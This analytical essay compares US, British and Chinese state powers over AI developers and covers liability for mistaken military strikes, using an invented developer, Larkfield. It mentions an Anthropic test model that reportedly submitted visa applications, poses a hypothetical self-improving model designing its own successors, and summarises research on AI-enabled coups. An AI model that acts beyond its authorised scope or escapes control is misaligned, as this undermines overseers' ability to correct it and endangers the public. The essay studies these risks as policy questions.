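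Buying models creates further dependence. Britain's best-known defence contracts in this area are with cloud and data companies. Google Cloud won a £400 million contract in September 2025 to supply the Ministry of Defence with computing cut off from the public internet. A Palantir contract for data analysis to support military decisions, worth about £240 million over three years, became public in January 2026. Public descriptions of it do not identify which language models, if any, the software uses. GCHQ reportedly agreed in 2021 that it, MI5 and MI6 would use Amazon's cloud for secret material.

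If the Ministry of Defence used Larkfield-5 through Larkfield's American servers, an export directive like the one of June 2026 could end its access within hours. A copy on isolated British computers would keep running, but an American ban could still stop Larkfield from repairing or replacing it. The limits that Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with the Pentagon would not help the British public much, because their surveillance clauses protect Americans.

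### China's legal powers

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand that help. Anyone who obstructs them can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. The law does not mention AI, but an agency could plausibly use it to request a developer's model weights or its foreign customers' conversations.

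Legal experts disagree about how far the duty reaches. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations, and lawyers for the telecoms company Huawei relied on such limits when they argued that China could not force it to spy through its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording hardly matters, because a Chinese company has no realistic way to resist the government in court. Clarke's argument seems stronger. No order to an AI company under Article 7 is public, but recipients must keep such orders secret, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist.

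In China, a company with at least three Communist Party members is normally expected to have a party organisation, and company law requires the firm to accommodate it. In a private company, the organisation does not automatically control product decisions, though senior managers may belong to it. The state can also buy a small stake with special rights. In 2021, a state-backed investor took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board.

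Chinese officials have reportedly also tried to keep AI researchers at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had strongly advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers against travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. It did not describe a formal ban. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed their passports to the company's parent. Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

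Military-civil fusion is China's policy of moving technology, people and money between the civilian economy and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and later took charge of the commission that oversees it. Judging by procurement data, the army seems to have a market to buy from, much as the Pentagon does, and not every Chinese technology company works for it. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes won many of the contracts, but about three-quarters of the 338 organisations that had won at least two were newer suppliers with no declared state ownership.

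### Evidence that the army uses DeepSeek and Qwen

Tenders are good evidence that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants these models. In October 2025 Reuters identified a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. However, a tender is only a request to buy, and Reuters could not confirm that all the products it found in tenders, patents and research papers had been built.

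The reported uses range from military vehicles and battlefield planning to medical care. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, presented a support vehicle that it said used DeepSeek and could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers in Xi'an claimed that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners, but this speed does not show that the assessments were good. A PLA hospital announced in March 2025 that it was using a DeepSeek model to suggest treatments.

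The claim that the developers themselves help the army depends much more on statements by American officials. One official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and related organisations. Reuters could not verify the claim of direct support. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military target the United States. The newspaper could not confirm the allegations, and Alibaba denied them. The officials may have had secret evidence, but they were also arguing for tighter restrictions on Chinese technology.

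The PLA does not need the companies' help to use their published weights. A contractor can download a DeepSeek model, install it on an isolated military network and retrain it on military documents without anyone at DeepSeek knowing. Chinese military researchers did something similar with an American model. In a 2024 paper, they described ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool they had built from a version of Meta's Llama. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called any PLA use unauthorised, but it could not stop the researchers.

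DeepSeek's own earlier licence also prohibited military use "in any way". In January 2025 the company released its R1 model under a standard open-source licence with no such limit. Businesses prefer licences with few conditions, which is a simpler explanation for the change than a favour to the army, though that is also possible. A mention of DeepSeek in a tender is therefore good evidence of which models the PLA prefers, but almost no evidence of whether the state controls DeepSeek.

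### Where the state's wishes meet the companies'

Chinese developers want foreign customers, good chips and a strong reputation among programmers, and they can lose all three if they have ties to the military. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on a trade blacklist for allegedly helping China's military to modernise, which Zhipu denied. Chinese developers therefore have a commercial reason to keep their distance from the army, or at least to appear to.

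The Chinese state can still push developers hard. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training runs kept failing, and DeepSeek lost months before it went back to Nvidia for training and tried to use Huawei's chips only for running the finished model.

Beijing has shown more direct control over what the Chinese public may use. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment, overseen by the Cyberspace Administration of China, before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Under technical guidance from 2024, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, many of them political, and no more than 5 percent of a set of acceptable ones. The 5 percent limit prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

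These rules do not cover models that a company uses internally or does not offer to the public in mainland China. They therefore exclude military systems and largely exclude models offered abroad. A foreign user who downloads a model's weights can also retrain it to stop refusing political requests.

### The three countries compared

| | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Voluntary, through CAISI and the NSA | Voluntary, through AISI; Washington has asked companies to delay it | Compulsory assessment for many public chatbots; intelligence agencies can demand help |
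| Limits on use | Contracts, company policies and law; the Pentagon wants any lawful use | British law and the supplier's terms | Content rules for public services; open licences leave the army largely free |
| Who may stop a release | The company; the Commerce Department has used export controls | The company; ministers have no general power to stop it | The Cyberspace Administration for public services; party leaders can also apply pressure |

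China has the strongest formal rule on access, but its published tests concentrate on what a chatbot tells the public. Britain cannot compel access, yet it has produced one of the most informative public tests of hacking ability. A compulsory British test might be worse if companies sent only what the law required, left their safeguards on and provided no engineers to help.

The American dispute over limits on Claude could hardly arise in the same form over an open DeepSeek model. The PLA has the weights and a licence with no military restriction, so it does not need to ask the developer for different terms. If Chinese companies kept their best models closed, the PLA would need their cooperation, and the National Intelligence Law and the party's influence would matter more. Britain, by contrast, may have to accept both a company's terms and another government's.

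Of the three governments, China's can most easily block a chatbot's release to its own public. The American government showed in June that it can take a closed model off the world market. Britain would need new legislation or American help to do either.

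## Government powers over AI companies in an emergency, and who answers for harm

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, but a company can also do dangerous work with a model it never sells. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, tells the White House that its unreleased Larkfield-6 is designing its own successors, each better at AI research than the last. Officials might want to find out what is happening, keep spies out, stop the work or take it over. Congress has not written a law for this situation, so officials would have to use older ones.

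| Power | Legal test | What it could compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | The president considers the order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | Priority for government orders, and perhaps acceptance of new contracts | Little tested beyond priority for existing products |
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | The government needs the information to administer the Act or assess an industry | Reports on training and tests | Provides information only |
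| Export controls | An export would threaten national security or foreign policy | Cutting off foreigners, including employees | Americans can keep working at home |
| Emergency economic powers | A declared emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad | Freezing property and blocking deals in which foreigners have an interest | Fits a domestic danger badly |
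| Classification | The government owns, produces or controls the information, and its release could damage national security | Secrecy | Does not cover a company's independent research |
| Seizure | Authority from Congress, and just compensation | Handing over buildings, chips and weights | No statute clearly covers an AI model |

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work, which the Pentagon does routinely. It also lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he chooses and require companies to accept contracts. James Baker, a former chief judge of the armed forces' appeals court, described the allocation clause as the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Rozenshtein (2026),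 in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, considers the priority power well established and the broader powers largely untested. The government used the broader powers to ration copper and aluminium in the 1950s and to redirect medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The president might try to stop Larkfield-6 by allocating Larkfield's data centre to other defence work, which would leave no computers free to train the model. The Act's wording could cover such an order. But its purpose is to increase industrial production, and a judge might well doubt that Congress meant it to halt research.

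Title VII is a better basis for finding out what Larkfield is doing. President Biden used it in a 2023 order, which Trump later rescinded, to make AI companies report on their training, safety tests and model weights. Another provision lets competitors make joint plans for national defence under government supervision, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. If the leading developers were willing to stop self-improvement research together, the provision could remove one of their main legal worries about agreeing to do so.

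That provision is permanent, but most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A House bill would extend it for five years. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Energy Department was still announcing projects under the Act in October, including $42 million for a gas pipeline. This suggests that Congress kept at least part of the Act in force, but it does not prove that the president can still issue new orders under Title I, because Congress had already made the money available until September 2027. When the Act lapsed in 2025, the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not award new priority contracts, though they could arguably place new orders under existing ones.

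The pipeline also shows how broadly presidents interpret "national defense". Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, objects that the law has become a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the economy. If a court accepts a gas pipeline as a defence project, it would surely accept a self-improving AI, so Larkfield would do better to challenge what the order demanded.

### Could the Pentagon have forced Anthropic to retrain Claude?

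Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic but never issued an order. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported the threat on 24 February, and the government has not disputed Anthropic's account of the meeting. Three days later, the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, as Lawfare noted.

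Whether an order would have been lawful depends on what it required. The Pentagon could have demanded Claude without the contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Rozenshtein expects that the government would have argued that this was the same product on different terms, since the weights would not change. Anthropic would have replied that the limits were part of its service and that it sold no version without them. The regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its usual terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side had a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein gave the government a slight advantage because the allocation clause is so broad.

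An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks more like a new product. Some agencies believe they can require companies to make products that those companies do not normally make, but Baker argues that Congress would have had to grant this power clearly. Courts are also sceptical when officials claim vast powers under ambiguous laws. The government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Anthropic could argue that training a model involves editorial choices, which the First Amendment protects, but courts have not settled that question.

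The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help it unlock iPhones, in one case by writing new software. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of these requests because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a law that mainly helps courts enforce their own orders, so an order under the Defense Production Act would have a stronger initial legal basis.

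Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) described the threat as an attempt to make Anthropic redesign its product's safety features. That probably overstates the threat, because the two limits were contractual and Hegseth could have demanded their removal without asking for retraining.

Anthropic would probably have obeyed an order under protest, since wilful disobedience is a crime, and asked a judge to suspend it within days. A president facing a fast takeoff might not care much about losing in court a week later. Baker notes that simply having a power available can be enough leverage. When Hegseth made his threat, rival companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

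### Export controls and emergency economic powers

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. Unlike Anthropic in June, Larkfield knows the nationality of everyone who uses its model, because they are all employees, so it could exclude the foreigners and let the others continue. Losing many of its engineers would slow the work, though Larkfield-6 might be doing most of the research by then. The Act also exempts most licensing decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so a company cannot easily appeal them.

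The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president freeze property and block transactions after declaring an emergency. Treasury uses it for most sanctions. The threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", but the danger from Larkfield-6 would start in Larkfield's own data centre. Officials could argue that the real threat was Chinese theft, or that Larkfield's foreign investors brought it within the law. Courts have interpreted foreign "interest" in property broadly. But in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had based on the Act, which makes a very creative reading riskier. Under the Act, the government can take ownership of property only from foreigners involved in hostilities or attacks against the United States.

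### Secrecy from the moment of creation

An official can classify Larkfield-6's results only if the government has some claim to the information. The government could gain that claim by paying for the next stage of research, since it can classify work that a contractor produces for it. Classified test results from the NSA would also stay classified after Larkfield received them. Larkfield could still discuss what it discovered on its own, unless export rules or a contract prohibited it.

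The Atomic Energy Act has no such gap, because its "restricted data" covers all data about designing atomic weapons or producing their fuel, whoever works it out, until the government decides to release it. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had used unclassified sources and interviews, but a judge still blocked publication. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the ban was constitutional.

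Congress has never passed an equivalent law for AI, largely for historical reasons. When it wrote the nuclear rules in 1946, nearly everyone in the country who knew how to build a bomb had worked for the government. AI researchers, by contrast, published their main methods for decades, and companies around the world use them in ordinary products. A law that classified all "data about training powerful AI" would make university textbooks secret. Limiting the law to the methods behind a particular self-improving model would require Congress to describe something that does not exist yet.

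The case for such a law is stronger in one respect than it was for the bomb, because Morland's readers would still have needed plutonium, while a person who obtains a model's weights needs only computers. But secrecy from the moment of creation would also stop a researcher at another company from warning colleagues that the same method had made a model hard to control.

### Taking the company, and paying for it

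The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, but a president cannot do so on his own authority. In April 1952 Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he had no power to do it. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that part expire in 1953. A 1948 law on conscription still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. Congress wrote that law with factories in mind, and a court would have to decide whether it applied to an AI model.

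If Congress authorised a seizure, Larkfield would probably get compensation afterwards rather than an injunction to stop it. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property, so the government might owe compensation even if it copied the weights and left Larkfield with the original. The amount would be very hard to estimate, because a company might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if its new model was safe and very little if the government had good grounds to forbid the model's use.

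The government also could not seize the researchers. They could resign immediately, and the officials who took over might then be running a model that none of the remaining staff understood.

### Who would be in charge

The president would decide, but his powers are spread across several departments. Commerce runs export controls and, under a 2012 executive order, handles Defense Production Act orders for most industrial goods and services. Treasury runs most sanctions, and the NSA has the secret tests. In RAND's exercises, the Principals Committee had two hours to coordinate all of these.

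Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a broad mandate to keep America ahead in AI, protect Americans' interests and consult groups from AI companies to religious organisations. The force's other leaders include Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

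According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. The period ends around 12 February 2027. The members asked the president's science advisers for a report on three topics: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last would cover Larkfield-6.

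*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned the companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. The early results are a charter, a commissioned report and a plan for a reporting system. The Force has no statutory powers of its own, though some of its members' agencies do.

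Its members also disagree about oversight. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have encouraged some oversight, while David Sacks and Michael worry about slowing developers down. Curi's sources also say that Commerce manages the voluntary reviews of new models, although Trump's June order gave the NSA the leading role in testing them for hacking ability. Kupor thinks the Force may end up recommending that several agencies divide AI regulation between them. That might suit routine rules, but Larkfield would still need to know which agency to call in an emergency.

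In November the Justice Department launched a separate Super Intelligence Task Force to keep "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology, according to *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026). In the defence authorisation act of December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee is a planning body and cannot give orders to developers. It is to study the path to AGI and its military consequences, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

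### Between contracts and nationalisation

A modest reform would require developers to tell the government when AI begins to sharply speed up their own research. Larkfield reported this voluntarily, but another company might wait until it had a better model or better legal advice. If only the White House received the report, Congress would not know about it and could not question the president. Sending the report to the congressional intelligence committees as well would reduce that problem.

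Resident inspectors would guard against a company misjudging its model or playing down the risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at American nuclear power plants. But inspectors at an AI company would see its research plans and internal arguments, and a president could use that information against the company if it had criticised him.

Licensing would let the government stop dangerous training before it starts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in May 2023 that he favoured an agency to license the most capable models. Such an agency could refuse to let Larkfield train a successor until tests showed that the company could control it. The agency could also refuse a licence for political reasons, a risk that developers would take seriously after the government's treatment of Anthropic in February 2026.

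A golden share would give the government a veto over particular decisions without owning the whole company. The Trump administration obtained one in US Steel in June 2025, as a condition of the company's sale to Nippon Steel. In an AI company, the veto might cover moving model weights abroad or starting a self-improving training run, in case the directors put their investors ahead of everyone else. But the US Steel share gives its powers to Trump or a representative he chooses while he is president, which is an unusually personal form of public control.

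Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the US government would combine measures like these as AI became more important to security, without taking the companies over. Full nationalisation has also been proposed as an option. The testing bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would have the Energy Department prepare plans for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". Public ownership would remove the pressure to make money from a dangerous model, and a single authority could order work to stop.

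It would also put that authority in one place. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a leader normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials to seize power illegally, and that advanced AI could replace them. Their warning applies to a chief executive as well as a president, so leaving Larkfield alone is not safe either. A better compromise might let the president pause a self-improving project for 14 days, which would be enough time to examine the model, and require a court with security-cleared judges to approve any extension.

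### Who answers for a wrong target?

A commercial model can also do serious harm in ordinary military use. In the earlier example, an air strike destroyed a clinic that Larkfield-3 had misidentified as a weapons store. The victims' families might try to hold the commander, the United States or Larkfield responsible.

Under section 2(d) of NSPM-11, commanders "remain responsible and accountable" for meeting that section's obligations, which concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. The section does not mention mistaken strikes, so Horowitz's view that the memorandum keeps commanders responsible for what AI does rests more on its general praise of the chain of command. Military law applies more directly to a mistaken strike on a clinic. It requires officers to take feasible precautions to verify a target, and they are judged on what they could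 reasonably have known at the time.

That standard can excuse a lot. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. An officer who relied on a model that had passed its tests would have another excuse. If Claude helped produce about 1,000 targets in 24 hours in Iran, as The Washington Post reported, one person checking them all would have had about 86 seconds for each. In such a case, the senior commander's choice to work at that speed may be the more important decision.

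The United States itself is largely immune from lawsuits. Nobody can sue it without its consent. Congress gave general consent to negligence claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but the act excludes claims that arise from combat in wartime or that arise abroad. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that officials had linked to chemical weapons. The owner denied the link and sued, but in 2010 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because courts may not second-guess a decision to launch such a strike. The Pentagon can offer victims' families a condolence payment without admitting fault, but they have no right to one.

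Larkfield does not share the government's immunity automatically, but it could invoke *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned after a crash off Virginia. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held by 5 to 4 that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect under state law if it meets three conditions:

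1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The Court did not want juries to punish a company for a design the government had chosen. An official can see from a drawing which way a hatch opens, but nobody chose the feature of Larkfield-3 that made it confuse a clinic with a weapons store. That feature emerged in training, and neither Larkfield nor the Pentagon could locate it in the weights.

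Suppose the Pentagon specified that the model should misidentify no more than 2 percent of buildings, and in a test it misidentified 75 of 5,000, or 1.5 percent. The model met the specification, and Larkfield could argue that the government had knowingly accepted some mistakes. The families could reply that a limit on errors is a performance target and doesn't specify the design, so the Pentagon never approved the defect that killed their relatives. The test may also have included few clinics, and the model's answer depended partly on the officer's prompt and on the contractor's software that supplied the images.

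The duty to warn covers only dangers that the supplier actually knows about. Larkfield cannot see what happens on a classified network, and it may never have tested the model on clinics. A general warning that the model makes mistakes would be true but would hardly help an officer decide which reports to doubt. This limit may also discourage testing, because a company that tests less will find fewer faults that it has to disclose.

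*Boyle* fits much better when the Pentagon demands a particular change. If the Pentagon told Larkfield to remove a check that flagged possible medical sites, and Larkfield warned of the danger, the government would have made the choice and known the risk. If Larkfield acted under a Defense Production Act order, it could also cite a permanent section of the Act that protects companies from liability for complying. A president who forced a developer to drop its limits might therefore also free it from having to pay for the resulting harm.

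The families might lose even if *Boyle* did not apply. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the United States and the makers of the ship's Aegis air defence system. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both, reasoning that negligence law does not govern combat. The limits of that protection are uncertain, especially when a contractor does something the military never authorised.

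Congress could let the families claim compensation for a mistaken strike without proving who was at fault. The government would pay them and could then recover the money from a developer that had hidden a known defect. This would give developers a reason to report defects promptly, and the families would not have to show in court how a neural network had misread a photograph.
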